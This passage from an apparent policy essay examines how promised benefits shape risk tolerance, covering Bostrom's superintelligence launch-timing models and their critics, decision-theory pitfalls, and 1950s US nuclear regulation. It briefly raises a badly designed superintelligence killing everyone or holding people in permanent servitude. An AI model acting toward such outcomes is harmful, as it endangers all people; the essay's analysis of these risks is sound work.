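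A promoter who wants a regulator to tolerate more risk will therefore usually do better by promising cures than wealth. That can be legitimate, because longer lives are worth more to people who already have enough to live on. But it also means that an inflated medical promise does more damage than an inflated economic one. Before accepting more risk because of a medical promise, a regulator should ask how many deaths the technology would prevent, how soon, and whether anything else could prevent them.

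### Risky surgery for everyone alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a much larger medical benefit, that AI systems far more capable than people might cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Other writers have compared building such systems to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a heart patient's choice between a dangerous operation and a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

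The paper adopts a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. Their average remaining life expectancy is about 40 years. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. One divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400, so life expectancy would become 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

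(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97.1%. More generally, launching is better than never launching when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards were both longer and twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the assumed 35-fold increase in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, taking life expectancy from 40 to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If it added two years, the limit would be under 5%. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom conceded that he had chosen the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point.

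The simple formula also gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the next one. Bostrom observes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, even though the toss leaves life expectancy unchanged. His later models discount future years, usually by 3% a year, and assume that additional years gradually add less value. Applying those assumptions to the choice between launching now and never launching gives the following limits.

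| Assumptions | Limit if life expectancy becomes 1,400 years | Limit if it becomes 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 15% |
| Discounted, and life becomes twice as good | 72% | 58% |
| Discounted, twice as good, and additional years lose value | 61% | 47% |

A conventional discount rate cuts the headline figure by more than half. The limits on acceptable risk are still very high, and doubting the promised benefits lowers them less than one might expect. Suppose every year counts equally, but there is only a 1% chance that a successful launch would bring 1,400-year lives, and otherwise lifespans would stay as they are. Expected lifespan after a successful launch would be about 54 years, which would justify up to a 25% chance of killing everyone. This is a good reason to distrust any calculation in which benefits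 can grow without limit.

The limit also depends on what life would be like without superintelligence. Several participants in the online discussion objected that Bostrom gives no probability that medicine will greatly extend lives without it. If medicine extended lives as much as superintelligence would, and made life just as good, the limit would fall to zero. Bostrom does consider a sharp fall in death rates before launch, and finds that people should then wait longer. Other participants pointed out that his models treat death as the worst outcome, while a badly designed superintelligence might leave people in permanent servitude.

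### Waiting for a safer operation

Never launching and launching today are not the only choices. A patient can put off an operation until surgeons have improved, at the risk of dying in the meantime. Bostrom's next model gives society the same option. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate as safety research advances, while 2.5% of people die each year. The best time to launch, t\*, is

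t\* = (1/r) × ln( p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

where r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now.

If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait 9.4 years before launching. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, they should wait 3.9 years. If it removes only 1%, they should launch immediately, because too many people would die while waiting for a small improvement. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and progress is neither very fast nor negligible.

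The formula can also be rearranged to show how much risk should remain at launch. If every year of life counts equally, that risk is 69% when safety research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, 19% when it removes 10%, and 3.4% when it removes half. The option of waiting thus lowers the tolerable risk from 97% to 19% in the 10% case, with no change in the promised benefit. At 19% risk, another year of research would cut the risk by just under two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, about four-fifths of whom would have survived a launch, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

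Bostrom then varies the speed of safety research. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. In one scenario, such a system already exists and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the following year, and 5% after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. If developers can choose their pace, many of his scenarios favour reaching the dangerous capability sooner and pausing before launch, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

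This advice depends on the assumed burst of progress, for which the paper offers a plausible argument but no measurements. It also requires someone to be able to stop at the critical moment, when competition may be fiercest. Bostrom acknowledges that a company can pause on its own only while it leads its rivals, and that current leads are only months long. He doubts government pauses for other reasons, such as the risk that they could push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become permanent bans.

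### Counting people who do not exist yet

On an *impersonal view*, possible future people count as well, so extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. Häggström gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected loss is 8,000 lives if only the present population of eight billion counts, but ten billion lives if we use the conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth from Bostrom's own earlier work.

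If eight billion people each gained 1,360 years, the total benefit would be about 11 trillion years of life. If extinction prevented 10¹⁶ future lives of 70 years each, the loss would be 700,000 trillion years. The highest acceptable risk would then be about 1 in 64,000, compared with 97% on the person-affecting view. The technology and the odds are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from whether future people are counted.

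That comparison assumes future people gain nothing from the technology. Jones tests the opposite assumption by considering an AI that brings unlimited consumption, with γ = 2, and lowering the discount rate so that future generations count for more. If the AI does not reduce mortality, the acceptable extinction risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discount on future well-being disappears. If the AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer.

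On the impersonal view, concern for future generations therefore leads to caution only if those generations could get the technology's benefits without this particular gamble. In Jones's model, refusing the AI leaves all later generations with the old death rate. If people could instead develop the same technology more safely a century later, refusing it now would deprive only the generations in between of its benefits, while extinction would still prevent all later generations from existing.

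Delay still carries some risk on this view, since something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Aaronson's 2% rests partly on the hope that AI would protect people from other dangers. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance were 0.1%, waiting a year would do far less harm than in the person-affecting model, where the loss is the 2.5% of people who die each year from any cause.

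*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that governments should be very reluctant to impose concrete harm on living people for speculative benefits in the distant future, because only short-term consequences are predictable with any reliability. This is a strong objection to claims about how a slightly earlier or later launch would affect the world in a thousand years. It is weaker against arguments about extinction because, as a participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper pointed out, the long-term effect of everyone dying is easy to predict.

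Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. Another participant reran Bostrom's waiting model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay lowered people's life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years. By Bostrom's formula, it would also lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%, so even modest concern for future generations can reduce the tolerable risk by about two-thirds.

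### Consent, and what people want besides long lives

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, criticises Bostrom's paper more sharply in *Full speed ahead!*, objecting that Bostrom does not discuss consent. Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes the omission conspicuous, because a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. In that comparison, developing superintelligence would be a single operation on eight billion people.

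In his 2025 paper, Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would be unworkable. He also reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that anything less than a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He later suggested a solid majority of the world's population as the minimum.

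A majority could still impose the gamble on a minority, and the models give reasons to expect disagreement. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. A vote against launching would leave some of them to die without a treatment they wanted. Withholding a possible cure is not morally equal to exposing someone to a new danger, but in both cases a vote can settle who has the authority to decide without making the decision fair to everyone. The fifth check therefore covers both whether exposed people had a say and whether they share the benefit.

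Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom mostly reduces people's interests to the length and quality of their own lives. Many people also want their children to grow up, or humanity to continue. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but only for people alive now. He suggests that these concerns may roughly cancel out, since grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would accept a faster launch for their grandparents'. Häggström replies that this calculation leaves out his own concern for future generations. He doubts that an average person, offered a thousand-year life, would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030.

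He gives no survey evidence for that guess, and the evidence on what people want is mixed. A participant in the online discussion cited research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a plain question about human extinction did not regard it as uniquely bad. The participant also took falling birth rates and low savings as signs that most people give distant generations little weight. Others replied that people can care less about future generations than about their own families and still care a great deal whether future generations exist.

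Bostrom answered several of these criticisms in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, and that he regards it as one component of a more plausible mixture. He also agreed that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, but argued that an analysis of the odds can inform that decision, whoever has the right to make it.

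Critics also objected to a footnote in which Bostrom allows that x could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The same arithmetic would then favour a policy certain to kill 96% of people so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, not that such risks are acceptable. The model leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed and the declining value of additional years, which is why he built the other models. He added that killing part of the population at random may be morally different from letting a technology proceed, even when the totals match.

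The paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the passage that restricts the analysis to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom can tell critics that he only calculated where the person-affecting view leads and recommended nothing. A participant in the online discussion predicted that people would nevertheless use the surgery comparison and the slogan to vaguely suggest that faster development is desirable. Still, the paper's caveats are explicit, and a government that cited 97% as its risk tolerance would be misusing the result. To justify that tolerance, it would have to show that the promised lifespans are realistic, that no safer route leads to them, and that it may disregard future generations and the wishes of the people it puts at risk.

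## When does weighing expected benefits against risks mislead?

The thresholds that Jones and Bostrom calculate assume that the benefit and the odds of catastrophe are known. In practice a regulator has only estimates of both, and even honest estimates can mislead in predictable ways. People who are neither greedy nor swayed by feeling can still go wrong by choosing the project that looks best, by letting many groups decide separately, by trusting a calculation of a very small risk, or by ignoring what they could learn by waiting.

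### The most promising project is probably overrated

Suppose an agency can fund one of ten medical technologies, each of which would save 1,000 lives. The agency has to rely on estimates that are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 300 lives. If it funds the technology with the highest estimate, it will expect to save about 1,460 lives on average but will save only 1,000.

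The project with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, an effect that Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A project can rank first because it is good or because the error in its estimate happens to be large and favourable, and the largest favourable error tends to grow as people compare more projects. When the options are equally good, the top estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten, according to Smith and Winkler's table, as reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019).

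The proof is short. Let the chosen option have estimate V and true value μ, and let the option that is really best have estimate V′ and true value μ′. V is at least as large as V′, or the agency would have chosen differently, and μ is no larger than μ′. Therefore

V − μ ≥ V′ − μ′

If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, the agency's disappointment, averages zero or more.

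Overestimating the benefit B also inflates the tolerable risk, B/L, where L is the loss from an accident. If an accident with the technology would kill a million people, saving 1,000 lives justifies a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident. If the benefit is overestimated at 1,460 lives, a chance of about 1 in 685 appears justified. The same mechanism can make a technology look safer than it is. A company that compares ten designs and builds the one with the lowest estimated accident rate has probably underestimated that rate.

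The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, and with a gap of two it is 0.21. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced Smith and Winkler's original 0.22 and 0.05 because their simulation had contained an error. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If all the estimates rest on the same forecast, they will be too high or too low together, so picking the highest adds less bias, though the forecast itself may still be wrong.

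Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agency would have expected before the analysis. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the correction is

corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

Suppose technologies of this kind save 1,000 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 150. Analysts estimate 1,300 lives for a conventional vaccine, with a typical error of 75, and 1,600 for an untried gene therapy, with a typical error of 300. The formula gives the vaccine an α of 0.8 and the therapy an α of 0.2. The corrected estimates are 1,240 for the vaccine and 1,120 for the therapy, so the vaccine is now the better choice.

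*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that choosing the option with the highest estimate need not be a bad decision, although believing that estimate is a mistake. This holds when all the estimates are equally uncertain, because correcting them leaves their order unchanged. But new technologies often compete with well-understood alternatives, and the more speculative option is then more likely to win by error, as with the gene therapy.

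*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that the correction removes the bias completely only if the prior average and spread match reality, which is hard to establish for a technology with few precedents. The post also describes an alternative that needs no prior, which is to choose the project with one set of estimates and value it with a second, independent set. Errors in the second set did not influence the choice, so they are as likely to be unfavourable as favourable. An independent estimate, the first of the five checks, is therefore useful even when nobody has a stake in the answer.

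### One optimist is enough

In 1859 the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have introduced rabbits and had not, but it took only one person who thought it was a good idea. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that well-meaning people who can each act alone will do harmful things too often.

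If a single group has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, and N groups decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten laboratories each independently have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful experiment and running it, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one proceeds about 65% of the time. Whether the experiment goes ahead depends on the most favourable opinion, even though the average opinion may be accurate. A large promised benefit can raise this risk by attracting more laboratories to the field, even if no laboratory becomes less careful.

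Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should share their evidence, demand a higher expected benefit before acting alone, or defer to a vote or an established institution. If the experiment needed the approval of six of the ten laboratories, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. This improvement depends on the laboratories making independent mistakes. If all ten trusted the same flawed study, they would be wrong together 10% of the time, and voting would not help. A vote among those who can act will also tend to favour enthusiasts, because groups that considered the project harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out.

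The same arithmetic applies when any one body can block a good project. If a beneficial technology needs the consent of ten bodies, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, at least one will refuse 65% of the time. Requiring more approvals keeps a single optimist from going ahead alone but gives each pessimist more power to block the project, whereas a majority rule limits the influence of both.

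*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws its main objection from history. It builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that mavericks and dissidents have often brought about progress that their contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that older societies may have been so deferential that extra unilateral action did them good. Neither reply settles whether unilateral action has done more good than harm. But useful leaks and heresies are weak evidence about actions that could cause a catastrophe, because the worst outcomes of leaks and heresies were far less severe.

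### A tiny risk is only as reliable as the argument for it

A safety report may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

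If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the possibility of a flaw contributes a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from that possibility.

One in a thousand is not an unusually high error rate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in top journals. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. American weapons designers expected the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

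The most extreme risk estimates concern particle colliders. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the yearly chance of creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth at less than two in a billion. The analysis reached that figure in about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

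The argument that the collider was safe had a flaw that went unnoticed for the collider's first five years. It treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. After correcting for this, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom still put the yearly risk below one in a trillion. Experts can miss an important flaw in a safety argument, but such a flaw doesn't necessarily mean the technology is dangerous.

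The probabilities in the formula are hard to defend, and a determined critic could make any activity look dangerous by doubting the argument for its safety. Ord and colleagues answer that where no plausible mechanism for disaster exists, as with dropping a pencil, acting and not acting seem equally likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, they ran the calculation in reverse. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified that level of confidence. Using the formula this way is more useful because the people who vouch for safety can see what they still have to show.

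Independent arguments are the best protection against error, since all of them would have to fail. The collider's own report on black holes gave three. First, physicists expect such black holes to evaporate. Second, if they did not evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

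Doubt about the argument matters less when the reported risk is larger. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the Atomic Energy Commission's one-in-a-million estimate was wrong and the real risk was one in a thousand. The overall risk would then be about 11 in a million, which is eleven times the official estimate but still well below the tolerance of 1 in 3,400 in the earlier example. Doubt also affects expected benefits less, since a 1% chance that the case for cheap electricity was completely wrong would reduce them by only 1%. Errors in the argument therefore distort a calculation most when it weighs a likely benefit against a tiny chance of disaster.

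### Why a positive expected value may not be enough

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an irreversible project can be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. Their example was building on wild land, which nobody can fully restore afterwards.

A two-period example shows why. A new technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case it brings a benefit of 10 in each period. It has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case it causes a net loss of 25 in each period. The units could be billions of dollars. If a government deploys it now and can never withdraw it, the expected value is

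0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6

The technology passes the usual test. But if the government waits one period, learns whether the technology is safe and deploys it only if it is, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting gives up a period of benefits but avoids the harm entirely.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 6 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 3 |
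| Deploy now, withdraw if harmful | 11 |

The *option value*, what the government gains by keeping its choice open until it knows more, is the difference between 8 and 3. It disappears if the government learns nothing. If the government can withdraw the technology, deploying now is the best choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to companies adopting AI, adds that waiting has option value only if the decision-maker will be free to choose later. A government that expects to give in to pressure after the delay, whatever it has learned, gains nothing by waiting.

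A larger benefit can still justify deploying now. If the loss stays at 25, deploying now is better than waiting once the benefit exceeds 12.5 per period. But more capable technologies may also do more harm. If the benefit and the loss both double, deploying now is worth 12 and waiting is worth 16, so the advantage of waiting grows from 2 to 4.

### When a better technology should spread more slowly

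*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model that assumes harm grows with capability. Society can adopt a new technology sector by sector. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to give it up. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will happen.

In the paper's illustration, the chance of an eventual disaster starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce that chance to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. Damage in each sector ranges from one to five times the sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. The old technology grows at 2% a year. Society should take about 40 years to adopt the new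 one everywhere if it grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but it also increases the damage society could be stuck with. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices only a small share of them.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate of 4% a year. At that rate, a permanent loss that grows at 2.6% has a present value of about 71 times its first-year size, and one that grows at 3.8% has a present value of 500 times. The direction of the effect depends on the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth should speed up adoption where the damage is smaller than the sector's output. Their result is a reason not to assume that a more productive technology should always be rolled out faster, but it does not show that a particular technology should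 wait.

The model also assumes that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that some harms appear only in use. If the government in the two-period example can withdraw the technology, it may then be right to deploy even when it expects to lose at first. With a 35% chance of harm, the first period has an expected value of −2.25. But the second has an expected value of 6.5, because the government continues only if the technology has proved safe.

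Where adoption is irreversible, the value of a limited trial depends on how likely it is to reveal harm. If the government deploys at a tenth of full scale and this reveals whether the technology is harmful, the expected value is 7.8, nearly as good as waiting. Gans assumes instead that the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of the market that has adopted the technology. A 10% trial would then miss the harm nine times in ten and be worth only 3.75, less than immediate full deployment. The best starting scale would be 80%. Anyone who proposes a pilot therefore needs to explain how it would expose the harm.

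Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from using a technology and from the passage of time. Their regulator does not know how the developer learns, or how much more the developer stands to gain than society does. In their model, the regulator can best guard against the worst case by capping how much the technology can expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives.

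People can also use a delay to reduce the danger, as in Bostrom's waiting model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether an AI regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of delay. In his scenario, the most advanced system would carry 57 times the permitted risk without safety research, so researchers must halve the risk about 5.8 times. That would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The regulator has 30 months, including a year of permitted delay, so it cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

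Gan's most cautious policy reduces the total chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures are based on a forecasting group's judgements because nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

### The case for precaution

All these calculations need probabilities, even if only rough ones. Precautionary rules are for situations in which people have little basis for any. In its crudest form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone proves it safe, which would rule out almost everything. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a much narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would have people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule called *maximin*, but only under conditions that he adapts from John Rawls:

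- they have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have
- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could have outcomes they cannot accept.

Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which excludes the pencil that destroys the world.

The condition about gains in Gardiner's rule determines how much a promised benefit should count. Cures count for more than growth, as they do in Jones's model, but here the reason is that a patient with a fatal disease has no acceptable outcome to fall back on. The rule therefore gives no general reason to refuse dangerous medical research, though it may give a reason to people who would be exposed to the danger without benefiting from the cure.

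The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked stronger versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation creates risks of its own, so a rule against creating risks forbids both acting and failing to act. Stopping a vaccine programme to avoid a laboratory accident leaves people exposed to the disease, and refusing a power plant may keep a dirtier one running. People who find a precautionary rule clear are usually looking at only one of the dangers. Sunstein nevertheless accepts a precautionary principle for catastrophes. When regulators cannot reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe, they should be willing to pay for protection, as people do when they buy insurance, after considering the cost of the precaution and the risks it creates.

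Gardiner's and Sunstein's versions both withstand the objection that caution has drawbacks, but they work best when only one option could end in catastrophe. If a government fears both a pandemic that starts in a laboratory and a natural one that research could have prevented, it can use maximin to decide whether to allow the research only if one pandemic would be clearly worse. Otherwise, it has to use rough probabilities or look for an option that reduces both dangers, such as doing the research with safer strains.

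### When the expected loss is infinite

Weighing costs against benefits can also fail mathematically. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman studied losses with *fat tails*, meaning that the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss grows. He argued that such tails are hard to avoid when people must estimate the chance of unprecedented disasters from limited data.

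Expected losses can grow without limit even when worse outcomes are less likely. Jones's formula for well-being with γ = 2 is 7 − 1/c, which gives 6 at today's consumption (c = 1). Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of cutting consumption to a tenth, a 0.1% chance of cutting it to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance of cutting it to a thousandth, and so on. The first three outcomes reduce well-being by 9, 99 and 999, so they add 0.09, 0.099 and 0.0999 to the expected loss. Each further outcome adds about 0.1, so the total has no limit.

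Under Weitzman's theorem, people in conditions like these should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of present consumption for a little more in the future. No finite benefit could then justify the technology. If refusing the technology also leaves a fat-tailed danger in place, both options have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation cannot rank them.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the example, if each tenfold worse outcome were a hundred times less likely rather than ten times, the expected loss would be only about 0.1. Robert Pindyck added in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of extra consumption has an upper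 limit, a fat tail need not justify more spending on prevention than a thin one.

Weitzman suggested limiting the loss by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation. Jones's assumption that death counts as zero similarly means that nobody can lose more than 6, which reduces the expected loss from the fat-tailed technology from infinity to about 0.07. But this limit assumes the person-affecting view. The limit would be far higher on the impersonal view, and the technology's tolerable risk would then depend mainly on where the limit was set, which safety tests cannot determine.

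## Did the promise of cheap power distort nuclear safety judgement?

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against a tiny chance of disaster, with hardly any operating experience. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over safety regulation, employed historians and opened the files to them. One of them, Walker, says in *Containing the Atom* (1992) that the agency left his conclusions entirely to him. The files show that what officials believed about the risk sometimes differed from what they told the public.

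### What "too cheap to meter" meant

In 1954 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he foresaw an end to great famines and a much longer human lifespan. Supporters of nuclear power later argued that he meant fusion, which joins light atoms and was then the subject of a secret AEC programme. Commercial reactors use fission, which splits heavy atoms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* finds nothing in Strauss's papers to support the fusion reading. A few days after the speech, he repeated the prediction when reporters asked about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. A year later he called fusion a very distant prospect. Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, but the phrase became associated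 with the AEC.

Electricity companies disliked the promise of cheap nuclear power. The president of one utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a household's bill, and the trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion. Utilities expected nuclear plants to cost much more than coal plants for years to come.

The government had reasons besides cheap power to hurry. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 mostly to keep America's lead over the Soviet Union and Britain and to show that the atom had peaceful uses. A long-term need for energy was secondary. The pressure on safety decisions therefore came first from the desire to have a nuclear industry, whatever its electricity cost.

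### Promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the AEC responsible for developing weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the new technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, also wanted faster progress. In 1956 Congress narrowly rejected a bill that would have made the AEC build six reactors itself.

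That year a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design meant to make more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that it had too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Before the AEC had decided, Strauss let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. In August the commissioners approved construction three to one, on condition that the group answer the safety questions before operating the plant. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit on such terms, but he feared delaying "a very important program".

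The permit was defensible because the AEC could still refuse to let the reactor run, although refusing would have become more difficult as the company spent more money. The AEC's handling of the panel's report is harder to excuse. It offered the report to the Joint Committee only on the condition that it stay confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan, where the reactor would be built.

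Congress reacted in 1957 by giving the safety panel permanent legal status, making its reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor application. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, describe the staff study behind these reforms. The staff also considered taking regulation away from the AEC but accepted that this was premature, partly because two agencies would have had to compete for the few people with the necessary expertise.

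### The 1957 estimate and the cap on liability

The reforms passed as part of a law on accident insurance. To prepare for it, the Joint Committee had asked how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. The AEC gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which nine universities ran under contract. The resulting study, the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, became known by its document number, WASH-740. It assumed a reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat, enough to generate 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. In the worst of its three cases, a large release of radioactivity in very unfavourable conditions would kill 3,400 people, injure another 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

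The often-quoted probability of one in a million a year falls within a wide range of expert estimates, which Walker gives as one in 100,000 to one in a billion for each reactor. Even the highest of these is about one-thirtieth of the 1 in 3,400 tolerance in the earlier coal-plant example, so going ahead was reasonable on the AEC's own numbers.

Mazuzan and Walker report that the Brookhaven scientists described the work behind those numbers as hardly more than a list of the important factors and a rough approximation of the results. The scientists also declined to set an upper limit on the possible damage. The AEC sent the study to Congress with the alarming figures included, so it passed the check on publishing unwelcome evidence in 1957, after failing it a year earlier.

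Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry. General Electric told Congress that without further protection it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois. In response, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited liability for an accident to the combined $560 million, 8% of the worst-case property damage. If losses exceeded that limit, victims would have to ask Congress for the rest. The AEC had wanted government cover without a fixed limit, but Senator Clinton Anderson accepted a committee staff director's suggestion of $500 million to avoid giving the industry a "blank check".

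The Act guaranteed victims more money than a bankrupt utility could have paid, but it also moved part of the cost of a disaster from the companies to taxpayers and people living near the plant. Opponents in the coal industry asked why an industry that called itself safe needed such a law.

### The update that the AEC did not publish

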